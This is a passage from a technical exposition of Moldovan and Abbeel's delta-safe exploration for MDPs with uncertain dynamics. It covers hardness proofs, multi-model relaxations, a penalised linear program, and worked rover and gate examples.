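Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. One definition labels states or actions as safe or unsafe and keeps the planner away from the unsafe ones. In their example, the action sequence *a, a, b, a, b, a, b* and so on is safe at level 0.8, while *a* followed by *c* forever leads to a sink with probability 1. Both policies take *a* in the starting state and pass through state B. Neither that action nor B can be correctly labeled safe or unsafe, because safety depends on what the agent does in those states and how often.

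The stay-or-jump example shows the same thing with only one risky action. Forbidding the jump would rule out the 1/81 policy, the best one that meets the requirement, while allowing it without limit would let the agent jump immediately.

Another definition is too weak because it requires only that a way home exist in each model, and lets it differ between models. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, the agent can go from the start to a state B. The way back leads through U in one model and through L in the other, and each model has probability one half. A return policy exists in both models, but the agent doesn't know which one to follow. The trip is unsafe only if the wrong choice is fatal. If the wrong choice led back to B, an agent that picked at random each time would get home in both models.

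Moldovan and Abbeel write this definition as a requirement that, with probability at least δ under the belief, some return policy reaches home *with certainty*. This requirement is not always weaker than δ-safety, although they present it that way. If every model includes a 1% chance of an unavoidable breakdown, no return is certain in any model, so the requirement fails for every positive δ, even though the agent may be 0.99-safe. Averaging the best return probability in each model, as in the table above, does give a weaker requirement.

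Moldovan and Abbeel's last counterexample shows that a policy can be safe in the mean model but unsafe under the belief. From a state A, always choosing the action *a* is unsafe under a belief with two equally likely models, but safe in the mean of the two. The same problem appeared in the Mars simulation. When they imposed the 0.98 constraint on the mean model without a correction, the rover explored as poorly as it did with no constraint.

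### Where linearity breaks

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) introduced the name in its title for a finite set of models that share their states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities. Suppose the belief assigns probabilities $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$ to such models $P_1, \dots, P_K$. The same policy produces different visit counts in different models, so the program needs $K$ occupancy measures $x^1, \dots, x^K$, each with its own flow constraints.

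The return trip needs visit counts as well. Let $y^k(s,a)$ be the expected number of undiscounted visits in model $k$ between recall and arrival at home. For every state $s$ other than home,

$$\sum_a y^k(s,a) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\sum_a x^k(s,a) \;+ \sum_{s' \ne \text{home},\, a'} P_k(s \mid s',a')\, y^k(s',a').$$

The first term on the right is the probability that recall finds the agent in $s$. An inequality is enough here because it lets the program drop runs that will never get home, whose counts would otherwise be infinite. The return probability in model $k$ is then

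$$r_k = (1-\gamma)\sum_a x^k(\text{home},a) \;+ \sum_{s \ne \text{home},\, a} P_k(\text{home} \mid s,a)\, y^k(s,a),$$

and the safety constraint is $\sum_k \beta_k r_k \ge \delta$. All of this is linear, even though both policies are unknown. (Using counts for the return trip avoids the product of visits and return probabilities that would otherwise appear.)

But nothing so far makes the agent behave in the same way in every model. A solution could use one policy in model 1 and a different one in model 2, which an agent that doesn't know the model can't do. The outbound policies in models $k$ and $l$ agree if the visits to each action make up the same share of the visits to its state. Multiplying out the fractions gives

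$$x^k(s,a) \sum_b x^l(s,b) \;=\; x^l(s,a) \sum_b x^k(s,b)$$

for every state, action and pair of models. The return counts $y$ must satisfy the same equations. Each side multiplies unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

The set of solutions that use the same policy in both models isn't convex either. Suppose that always choosing *a* leads to one visit to a certain state in model 1 and two in model 2, while always choosing *b* leads to three visits in model 1 and one in model 2. Averaging the two solutions gives 0.5 visits with *a* and 1.5 with *b* in model 1, so the agent chooses *a* a quarter of the time there. In model 2, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so it chooses *a* two thirds of the time. The averaged solution therefore uses a different policy in each model, even though each original solution uses the same policy in both.

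The same equations appear in work on partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent sees an observation instead of the full state. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, combine copies of all the models into one large POMDP. Each hidden state pairs an original state with a model, and the agent observes only the original state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that a linear condition on the policy becomes a polynomial condition on the visit frequencies, with an explicit formula if the hidden state determines the observation, as it does here. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) works directly with the resulting program, which has a linear objective and polynomial constraints.

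The two-step method for known dynamics also fails, because it relied on one return policy being best from every state, whatever the outbound policy did. With several models, the agent's location at recall is evidence about which model is true. Suppose a room has two doors, and the left one leads home in model 1 and the right one in model 2. The return policy should take the left door if the outbound policy can reach the room only in model 1, and the right door if it can reach the room only in model 2. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for worst-case objectives, where there may be no policy optimal for every starting distribution.

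Memory also becomes more valuable when the dynamics are uncertain. In a single known model, policies with memory add no new occupancy measures. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two possible models, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but which action does which depends on the model. The best policy without memory chooses each action with equal probability every time, while a policy that remembers the first outcome always chooses correctly afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case discounted reward is 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it.

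Finding the best common return policy for a given outbound policy is a multi-model MDP, the problem studied in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024). The goal is to find one policy that maximises the reward averaged over a distribution of models. The policy may depend on the time step but not on earlier states. Su and Petrik's algorithm weights each model by the joint probability that the model is true and the agent is in the given state, and improves the policy until it reaches a local maximum.

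A local maximum can certify that an outbound policy is safe even if it is far from the best policy. Checking a given pair of outbound and return policies against $K$ listed models only requires solving systems of linear equations to find the return probability in each model, then averaging those probabilities. If the average is at least δ, the outbound policy is δ-safe, whether or not a better return policy exists.

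### The 3SAT reduction

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that imposing δ-safety is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Their proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals (variables or negated variables). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

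The proof turns a formula into an exploration problem as follows.

1. There is a home state D, a state S, and one state for each literal in each clause. The agent can move from D to S, from S to any literal in the first clause, from there to any literal in the second clause, and so on. From the last clause it can move to D.
2. A move out of a literal's state succeeds only if that literal is true. Otherwise the agent stays where it is, and since it has no other way out, it is stuck. Moves out of S and D always succeed.
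3. The belief gives the same probability to every assignment of truth values. With $m$ variables, there are $2^m$ possible models.
4. The outbound policy goes from D to S and waits there, so any recall after the start finds the agent in S.
5. To get home, the return policy has to pick one literal from each clause, and it succeeds only in the models where all its picks are true.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, every set of picks includes some variable together with its negation, so the agent never gets home in any model. If some assignment satisfies it, the return policy can pick literals that are true under that assignment, and the agent will get home in at least one model. Deciding whether the average return probability is above zero is therefore at least as hard as solving 3SAT.

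In their proof, Moldovan and Abbeel state that the outbound policy is p-safe "for any p>0" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But a satisfiable formula with $m$ variables guarantees an average return probability of only $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million when $m = 20$. The proof as written works for $p$ that small, but does not cover a safety level such as 0.98.

Their theorem is also about whether any δ-safe policy *exists*, and in this construction one always does, because the agent can stay at home. The proof instead shows that checking a given outbound policy is hard. Removing the option to wait at D and fixing the recall time at one step repairs the proof, because the agent must then be in S at recall.

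### Hardness at realistic safety levels

A different construction covers high safety levels. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, studies how to find one policy that maximises the average reward across an explicit list of MDPs. Brown's theorem states that deciding whether a given average is achievable is NP-complete, even for runs of three steps, and that approximating the best average within a factor of $7/8 + \epsilon$ is NP-hard for any positive ε.

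Each MDP in the proof represents one clause of a 3SAT formula, with the literals in a particular order. The agent visits the clause's variables in turn and chooses "true" or "false" for each. As soon as a choice satisfies the clause, the agent moves to a state called "done" and receives a reward of 1. There is no other reward, so the average reward is the probability of reaching "done", averaged over the MDPs.

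This carries over to return probabilities with small changes. The "done" state becomes home, the first step from home leads to the clause's first variable, and recall always comes after that step. If the third choice also fails, the agent falls into a pit. One model per clause is enough, with all models equally likely. A deterministic return policy without memory then assigns a truth value to each variable, and its average return probability is the share of clauses it satisfies. A randomised policy without memory does no better than the best assignment.

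If the formula is satisfiable, some return policy is certain to get home in every model. Otherwise, the best average probability of return across the models may be barely above 7/8. Random choices already achieve 7/8, because three of them all fail with probability 1/8. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so checking whether an outbound policy is 0.98-safe is NP-hard too, even though there are only as many models as clauses.

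Brown's proof doesn't work for policies that depend on the time step, which Brown tries to cover by including all six orders of each clause's literals. If each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones, a policy that answers "true" at the first step and "false" at the second reaches "done" in every model, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The return problem has no deadline, so one can fix the proof there by adding waiting steps so that the agent always meets a given variable at the same time.

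An agent with memory could give different answers in different clauses, so the construction does not apply to it, but memory does not make the general problem easy. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, cites a result that maximising the expected reward over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete for a set of models. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP.

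### Demanding return in every model

A designer may not want to average at all. The difficulty of finding one policy that works in every model depends on how many models there are and on how much certainty the designer demands. If policies may use memory, the known results are these:

| What the policy must achieve in every model | Fixed number of models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Reach home with certainty | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
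| Reach home with probability as close to 1 as desired | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach home with probability at least δ | NP-hard, even for two | NP-hard |

Certain return is easier to check than return with probability 0.98, because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. For two models, Raskin and Sankur first keep only the states from which return is certain in both. They then check that, in each model, the agent can still return with certainty without leaving those states. If it can, the agent chooses at random between the two models' return policies at every step. A move from the wrong policy never takes it to a state from which it cannot return, and eventually it picks the right policy for enough steps in a row to get home. If the agent sees a transition that is possible in only one model, it switches permanently to that model's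 policy.

When the requirement is a probability of at least δ, the problem is NP-hard for two models, even if the agent can never return to a state it has left. Raskin and Sankur conclude that the usual methods based on linear programming do not apply. They can write the problem as a system of quadratic equations if they limit the policy's memory to a fixed size.

van der Vegt and colleagues prove the PSPACE result for certain return with any number of models. If the policy must be memoryless, the problem is NP-complete, because one can guess a policy and check it in each model separately. Since certain return in every model is the same as being 1-safe, these results also apply to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition at δ = 1.

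However, memoryless policies can miss solutions, and a policy that works may need a lot of memory. In van der Vegt and colleagues' example, there are $2n$ models in $n$ pairs. The agent passes $n$ forks, and the direction it is sent at each fork rules out one model of a pair. It then has $n$ guesses at which model is true, just enough to try every remaining model, but it has to remember which of the $2^n$ possible sets of models remains.

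Requiring return with probability 1 is also stricter than requiring it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the difference with a deck missing one card. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and must then name the missing card. With probability 1, the player eventually sees the other 51 cards and knows the answer. If the deck instead contains one card twice and the player must name the duplicate, they can only guess the card that has come up most often. More looks make the guess more reliable, but never certain. Similarly, if a rover's models differ only in how often the ground gives way, repeated risk-free tests can make it more confident about which model is correct, but never certain.

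Worst-case demands are even harder to handle when the models form a continuous set rather than a finite list. Grand-Clément shows that it can be NP-hard even to evaluate the worst-case discounted reward of a single policy. In the proof, only the starting state gives a reward, and the worst model is the one that keeps the agent away from that state longest. Finding that model amounts to finding a tour of a network that visits every point exactly once, which is NP-hard.

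### What happens without a common policy

The product constraints are the only nonlinear part of the program, so dropping them leaves a linear program, which computes the version with separate policies for each model. This linear program is an outer relaxation, because every δ-safe policy still satisfies its constraints.

Suppose a rover leaves home through a one-way gate and enters a room with $K$ doors that look alike. One door leads home and the others lead to fatal drops. The belief assigns each door probability $1/K$ of leading home, and the rover is recalled while it is in the room.

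The relaxed program can use a different return policy in each model, so it picks the right door every time and gives a return probability of 1. A real rover has to use one policy. If it chooses door $i$ with probability $q_i$, it gets home with probability $q_i$ in the model where that door is the right one. Its average return probability is

$$\sum_{i=1}^K \frac{1}{K}\, q_i = \frac{1}{K}.$$

This holds for every choice of probabilities, and memory doesn't help, because the first wrong door ends the run. With 100 doors, the program would certify a trip as perfectly safe even though the rover returns from it only 1% of the time. Adding doors can make the ratio of the certified return probability to the actual one arbitrarily large.

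If recall comes at a random time, the rover is sometimes still at home when recalled, so its true return probability is at least $1-\gamma$. The ratio is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, but this bound is 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

Raskin and Sankur use a two-door example to show that meeting a worst-case requirement can take randomness. A rover that always takes the left door has no chance of succeeding in one model, while a rover that tosses a coin succeeds with probability one half in both. The two strategies have the same average probability of success over the belief.

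The size of the gap depends on the consequences of a mistake and on what the agent can learn before it has to commit. If a wrong door only led back into the room, a rover that kept choosing at random would get home with probability 1 in every model, and the relaxed program would be exactly right. In an example from van der Vegt and colleagues, the agent can ask questions before then that reveal the model, and a policy that remembers the answers always succeeds.

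Because the program is an outer relaxation, if it has no feasible solution, then no safe policy exists. But a feasible solution is no evidence of safety, so Moldovan and Abbeel keep the single return policy and use the mean model with a penalty for model error.

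## A linear program that errs on the safe side

Moldovan and Abbeel start from an exact identity. Under a fixed policy, the value averaged over the belief equals the value in the mean model, provided each reward includes a correction for model error. The exact correction depends on the policy, so it is no easier to handle than the original requirement. But a simple bound on the correction gives a penalty that a linear program can use.

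### The average value as a value in the mean model

Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $V_P(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ in model $P$. In each model, the value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the value of whatever state follows. Averaging over the belief therefore produces terms in which two uncertain quantities multiply each other. Each term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_P(s')] = \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[V_P(s')] + \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a))\,V_P(s')\big].$$

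The first part is what the mean model $\bar P$ would contribute. Adding up the second part over all next states gives the correction

$$\sigma_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a))\,V_P(s')\big].$$

Moldovan and Abbeel show in Lemma 3 that, from any starting state, a policy's value averaged over the belief equals its expected total reward in the mean model when each action earns its average reward plus $\sigma_\pi(s,a)$.

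The correction is a sum of covariances. It is negative when a transition is more likely in the models where it leads somewhere worse. In the example of the slope that is either always or never climbable, with equal odds, a rover at the bottom keeps trying to climb. A failed attempt leaves it at the bottom, which happens only in the model where the bottom has value zero, so $\sigma_\pi = -1/4$ per attempt. In the mean model the rover reaches the top after two attempts on average, so the corrections add up to $-1/2$ and lower the mean model's return probability from 1 to the true value of one half.

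The correction is positive in the example where the two ledges are either both sound or both rotten. The rover reaches the second ledge only if the first was sound, so the second must be sound too. At the first ledge, $\sigma_\pi = +1/4$, which raises the mean model's $1/4$ to the true $1/2$.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, give two assumptions under which the average value equals the value in the mean model. The unknown transitions out of different states must be independent, and the agent must never visit a state twice in one run. The ledges violate the first assumption and the slope violates the second. Luis and colleagues consider the second unrestrictive because adding the time step to the state stops any state from recurring. This doesn't help with a fixed but unknown slope, because all the copies of the slope share one unknown,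 which violates the first assumption.

To prove the lemma, Moldovan and Abbeel subtract the mean model's corrected value from the belief's average value. The difference $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Delta(s'),$$

and they conclude that it is zero everywhere. With discounting, zero is indeed the only bounded solution. The return trip has no discounting, though, and in a trap the equation reduces to $\Delta = \Delta$, so the proof needs one more step. If the return policy keeps the agent away from home forever in the mean model, starting from some set of states that it never leaves, it does so in every model to which the belief gives weight. The return probability and the correction are then both zero in that set, so the lemma still holds.

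A shorter proof of the discounted case uses a result from *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning a policy from a fixed dataset. Its "telescoping lemma" expresses the gap between a policy's value in the true model and in an estimated one as a sum of one-step errors, weighted by the visits in the *estimated* model. If we use the mean model as the estimate, its visits are the same whichever model is true, so averaging the one-step errors over the belief gives Lemma 3.

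### From the correction to the penalty

Computing $\sigma_\pi$ requires the policy's value in every model, and the policy is what the program is supposed to find. Theorem 2 removes this dependence for totals that always lie between 0 and 1, as a return probability does. If $P - \bar P$ is positive, multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 gives at least 0. If it is negative, the product is at least $P - \bar P$ itself. So $\sigma_\pi(s,a) \ge \sigma(s,a)$ for every policy, where

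$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min(0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a))\big].$$

This is the model-error penalty. Replacing $\sigma_\pi$ with $\sigma$ in the mean model gives a value that is never above the belief's average.

The penalty measures how far the models disagree with their mean about what an action does. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Since the probabilities in $P$ and $\bar P$ both sum to 1, the positive differences exactly balance the negative ones, and each side makes up half of the absolute total. Therefore

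$$\sigma(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big|\Big],$$

which is minus the expected total variation distance between a model drawn from the belief and the mean model. It is zero if all the models agree on the transition, even if the transition itself is random.

The conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper misprints $\min$ as $\max$ in Theorem 2. The algorithm in the same paper and the later full version both have $\min$. Because the positive and negative differences cancel, the misprint turns the penalty into a bonus of the same size. A program built from it would treat the agent as safer for using transitions it knows little about.

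Suppose a move either always succeeds or always fails, depending on the model, and success has probability $q$ under the belief. The distance from the mean is $1-q$ when the move succeeds and $q$ when it fails, so the penalty is $\sigma = -2q(1-q)$. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid of five equally likely heights, the penalty for moving into an unseen square is $-0.48$ from a height of 1 or 2 and $-0.32$ from a height of 3. It is zero from a height of 4 or 5, because the move can't fail.

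They also allow the probabilities out of a state to sum to less than 1, with the missing part leading to an end state where all reward stops. A designer can model a fatal fall this way. The end state is worth 0 in every model, so $\sigma$ needs no term for it and the bound still holds. This halves the penalty at the first ledge, from 0.5 to 0.25. (The equality with total variation distance then fails, because the missing probability differs between models.)

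The penalty for each state-action pair depends only on the belief about that pair, so it does not reflect correlations between pairs. Suppose that exactly one of the two ledges is sound, with equal odds, instead of both or neither. The mean model and the penalties stay the same, but the rover can never get home. Any lower bound that uses only these inputs and holds in both cases must therefore be zero or less, even when the true return probability is one half. Correlations affect the program only after an observation, when the agent updates its belief and the next program uses the new mean model and penalties.

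### Applying the bound twice

The requirement involves two journeys through an uncertain environment, so Moldovan and Abbeel apply Theorem 2 to each.

The return trip comes first. As before, the reward is 1 at home, where the process ends. The best return policy for the penalised mean model gives each state a certified return value $v^*(s)$, which solves

$$v^*(\text{home}) = 1, \qquad v^*(s) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_a \Big[\sigma(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big]\Big).$$

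By Theorem 2, an agent that follows this policy from $s$ gets home with probability at least $v^*(s)$, averaged over the belief.

The zero inside the maximum is an addition to Moldovan and Abbeel's equations. Without it, a rover in a crater where every action has uncertain results would pay the penalty at every step forever, and its value would be minus infinity. The zero amounts to letting the rover give up. That is legitimate because whatever it does after giving up, its chance of return can't be negative. As a linear program, the return problem is

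$$\min_v \sum_s v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\text{home}) = 1, \quad v \ge 0, \quad v(s) \ge \sigma(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with the last inequality for every action in every state except home. It differs from the program for known dynamics only in the penalty and in the use of $\bar P$.

On the outbound journey, let $h_P(s)$ be the probability that the return policy gets the agent home from $s$ in model $P$. Recall at a random time makes the overall return probability a discounted total, with a reward of $(1-\gamma)h_P(s)$ per visit. That total also lies between 0 and 1, so Theorem 2 applies again. There are two changes:

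- The discounted process moves with probabilities $\gamma P$, which multiplies the penalty by $\gamma$.
- The reward now varies with the model, but Theorem 2 needs only its average over the belief, and $v^*(s)$ is a lower bound on the average of $h_P(s)$.

The outbound problem is then

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} \big(\bar r(s,a) + \xi(s,a)\big)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to, for every state,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

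and

$$\sum_{s,a} \big[(1-\gamma)\,v^*(s) + \gamma\,\sigma(s,a)\big]\,x(s,a) \ \ge\ \delta.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $\xi$ is the exploration bonus and $\alpha$ is the starting distribution. The occupancy measure $x$ counts visits in the mean model, which may differ from the visits in any model the agent could face. The term with $\sigma$ accounts for that difference.

The agent's location at recall gives evidence about which model is true, but the bound does not use it. Dropping this evidence leaves a single penalised MDP in which one return policy is best from every state, so the two problems can again be solved in sequence.

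The two terms in the constraint have very different weights. One visit to a state contributes only $(1-\gamma)v^*(s)$, while one use of an uncertain transition incurs a penalty of $\gamma|\sigma(s,a)|$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $1-\gamma$ is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is nearly 1. The weights differ because a visit matters only if recall comes at that moment, whereas a wrong guess about a transition can change where the agent spends the rest of the run.

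### A slope that is probably climbable

We can illustrate the program by replacing the trap in the stay-or-jump example with low ground below a slope. The belief gives a 95% probability that the rover can always climb back and 5% that it never can. The rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$ stay the same, and $\delta$ is now 0.98.

The penalty for the climb is $-2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = -0.095$. The return equation for the low ground is $v = -0.095 + 0.95 + 0.05v$, so $v = 0.9$. The outbound moves are all certain and have no penalty. Discounted visits sum to 10. If $x_{\text{low}}$ of them are on the low ground, the constraint becomes $1 - 0.01\,x_{\text{low}} \ge 0.98$.

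| Constraint used | Most discounted visits to low ground | Reward | Actual return probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model, no penalty | 9 | 30 | 0.955 |
| Exact δ-safety | 4 | 18.89 | 0.98 |
| Penalised program | 2 | 14.44 | 0.99 |

Without the penalty, the rover descends at once and falls short of the required level. The penalised program keeps the rover safe but allows it only half as much time below as the requirement would permit.

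The outbound penalty can be even harsher. Suppose the rover could also climb back during exploration. Each expected attempt would add 0.0855 to a total that cannot exceed 0.02, so the program would allow less than a quarter of an attempt on average, even though a failed climb does no harm.

The program is therefore an inner approximation of δ-safety. Every outbound policy that satisfies its constraint, paired with the return policy from the first step, gets home with probability at least δ, averaged over recall time, chance and belief. This guarantee is no stronger than the one in the original definition. However, the program may exclude better exploration policies, or have no solution when a δ-safe policy exists. At δ = 1, it allows only actions that have the same outcomes under all the models, both on the way out and on the way back.

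Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of penalty under different assumptions in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their linear program is for an agent that must keep an expected cost below a limit. It uses a learned transition model in the flow constraints and adds a penalty to the cost of each state-action pair. The penalty is an upper bound on the distance between the learned model and the true one, and it shrinks as the agent collects data on the pair. A policy that satisfies the program then satisfies the true constraint with high probability, and this guarantee applies to one environment rather than to an average over a belief.

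The approach also extends beyond linear programs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with continuous states, where an agent hands control to a known cautious policy before its costs exceed a budget. To decide when, the agent would need the cautious policy's expected cost in the worst plausible model, but searching for that model is intractable. The paper instead uses the predicted dynamics and adds a multiple of their uncertainty to the cost at each step. It proves that the result is an upper bound on the worst-case cost.

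### Algorithm 1

Moldovan and Abbeel wrap the two problems in a loop that replans after every action.

1. Observe the current state and its surroundings, and update the belief.
2. Compute the exploration bonus, the mean model and the penalties from the new belief.
3. Solve the return problem for $v^*$.
4. Solve the constrained outbound problem for a policy $\pi_o$.
5. Among the actions that $\pi_o$ might take in the current state, take the one that scores best on the constraint.
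6. Stop when the bonus is zero everywhere, and otherwise repeat.

The second step can use any exploration method that works through a bonus. R-MAX, a classic one, adds the largest possible reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well. For the Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel used a bonus based on how much the rover could learn about the terrain from a distance. This bonus is the sum, over all squares, of the uncertainty about each square's height divided by the measurement noise at that distance.

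The first line of the printed loop assigns the current state to $s_0$, the symbol for home throughout the paper. The return problem then rewards getting back to $s_0$, so a literal implementation moves home to the rover's current state at each iteration. A rover that must return to a fixed base needs one variable for the base, which the return problem uses, and another for the current state, which sets the starting distribution $\alpha$ in the outbound problem.

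With a fixed home, the outbound problem can become infeasible, for instance after the rover discovers that a route back is blocked. The pseudo-code has no step for this case. In their 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel propose that the agent then ignore exploration and maximise safety. With the moving home, the problem has a solution whenever the agent can stay where it is with certainty, because staying there has a certified return value of 1.

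The choice of a single action in the fifth step is there to stop the random wandering of stochastic policies. Let $v^\sigma(s)$ be the left side of the safety constraint for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi_o$. The score of an action is

$$q^\sigma(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,v^*(s) + \gamma\,\sigma(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,v^\sigma(s').$$

Moldovan and Abbeel's printed version omits the last $\gamma$, although the transitions in the outbound problem include it. With this factor, the average score of the actions that $\pi_o$ mixes equals $v^\sigma$ for the current state, which the constraint keeps at δ or above. The best of those actions scores at least as well as the average, so taking it now and following $\pi_o$ afterwards is still δ-safe. Without the factor, the action that scores highest under the printed formula could have a correct score below δ.

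Computing $v^\sigma$ requires solving a further system of linear equations, with one equation per state, because the occupancy measure doesn't give it directly. Numerical solvers return tiny positive visit counts for actions that the exact solution never uses, so the implementation needs a threshold for which actions count as possible. Moldovan and Abbeel limited the solver's precision to $10^{-6}$ in the Mars simulation to avoid numerical instability.

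### Policy coupling

The workshop paper presents the same idea in a more general form, which Moldovan and Abbeel call "policy coupling". The designer specifies two distributions over transitions and rewards, $\mu$ for exploration and $\nu$ for safety. The problem is to find one policy that does well under the first and acceptably under the second:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V_P^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[V_P^\pi] \ge b.$$

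Only the policy links the two sides. This form covers other kinds of safety as well as the ability to return. A chemical plant could test new settings while keeping expected revenue above costs, and a robot helicopter could stay within speeds and angles from which experienced pilots know it would land safely with the controls off. The 2012 paper allows any number of such constraints at once, each with its own level.

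In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed two ways to approximate the problem. Both use the mean model and the correction from Lemma 3. The first keeps the exact correction but computes it for the previous solution's policy, solves the linear program, and repeats with the new policy. The iteration can oscillate forever between policies that may be arbitrarily bad. Limiting how much the visit counts may change in each round prevents this oscillation. If the limit applies to the Euclidean distance and shrinks as $1/i$ in round $i$, the method eventually reaches a local optimum, but each round becomes a quadratic program. Limits on the sum of the absolute changes, or on the largest one, keep the program linear and seemed to work well in practice.

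The second method replaces the unknown values with constant bounds, which gives a single linear program. If every value lies between $L$ and $U$, the correction is at least

$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[L \max(0, P - \bar P) + U \min(0, P - \bar P)\big],$$

or minus $(U-L)$ times the expected total variation distance. (The workshop paper prints the condition on $L$ and $U$ the wrong way round.) Setting $L = 0$ and $U = 1$ gives $\sigma$. A constraint on a plant's revenue would need a penalty as large as the whole range of possible revenues.

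*MOPO* allows values on both sides of zero and defines total variation distance without the factor of one half. Its formula would therefore give a penalty twice as large as $\sigma$ for a return probability, which lies between 0 and 1.

The safety requirement changed between the two papers. The 2011 grid test had no fixed home. A move counted as safe if some policy was guaranteed to return the rover to the square it had just left, using only the heights it already knew. Moldovan and Abbeel set the bound $b$ to 1. The moving home in the later pseudo-code resembles this older requirement.

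### What the program needs as input

The designer chooses the home state, the safety level δ, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the exploration bonus. Because the objective and the constraint share one occupancy measure, $\gamma$ must both discount exploration rewards and reflect how soon recall is likely. Using a different value for each would take a second occupancy measure, and requiring both measures to come from the same policy would make the program nonlinear.

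The outbound program needs the average transition probabilities, the average reward and the penalty for each state-action pair, all computed from the belief. It has one variable per pair, one flow constraint per state and one safety constraint. In simple terrain models the averages have closed forms. Otherwise, Moldovan and Abbeel suggest estimating them from sampled models, which can be processed in parallel.

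Sampling weakens the guarantee because Theorem 2 assumes exact averages. Very small samples also tend to make the estimated penalties too low, which is dangerous. With only one sampled model, every estimated penalty would be zero because the model equals the sample mean, and the program would treat that model as correct.

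## How loose the safe-side bound becomes

The penalised program never certifies more than the true average return probability, but it can certify much less. The gap is moderate when the return path depends on a single uncertain transition. Each additional uncertain transition widens it, as does uncertainty on the outbound path.

### One gate

Suppose the rover's only way home passes through a gate. Under the belief, the gate is permanently open with probability $q = 0.8$ and permanently closed otherwise. If the gate is closed, the rover stays where it is and can try again any number of times. The earlier grid test has this setup, with a true return probability of 0.8, while the mean model gives 1.

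The model-error penalty for an attempt is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$, so the certified return value satisfies

$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. For any $q$ of at least one half, the result is $v = 1 - 2(1-q)$. The program counts a 20% chance of failure as 40%.

In the grid test, Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer did not go east at δ = 1 but did at δ ≤ 0.6. They note that the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two. At a safety level of 0.7, going east would meet the requirement, but the program rejects it.

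The factor of two comes from the step that made the penalty independent of the policy. The exact correction for a rover that keeps trying the gate is $-0.16$ per attempt. If the gate is open, the rover reaches home more often than in the mean model, but the simple bound assigns no value to this gain, even though home is worth 1 in every model.

Moldovan and Abbeel report finding the factor in practice. For the return trip, half the penalty is provably enough if each uncertain move either always works or never works, and a failed move leaves the rover in place. The return policy from step one always chooses the same move in a given state, so if that move never works, the rover is stuck and its return probability is zero. If the move works, the rover is as likely to get home from its current square as from the next. With these values, the exact correction is at least $-q(1-q)$. This argument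 doesn't cover the outbound trip, because the outbound policy often randomises.

### Gates in a row

If the way home passes $m$ such gates, each one lowers the certified return value by the same amount, so

$$v = 1 - 2m(1-q),$$

or zero if this is negative. The true probability depends on how the gates are correlated.

| Gates | Mean model | Certified value | With half the penalty | True, independent gates | True, all open or closed together |
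|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with $q = 0.8$ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10, with $q = 0.99$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
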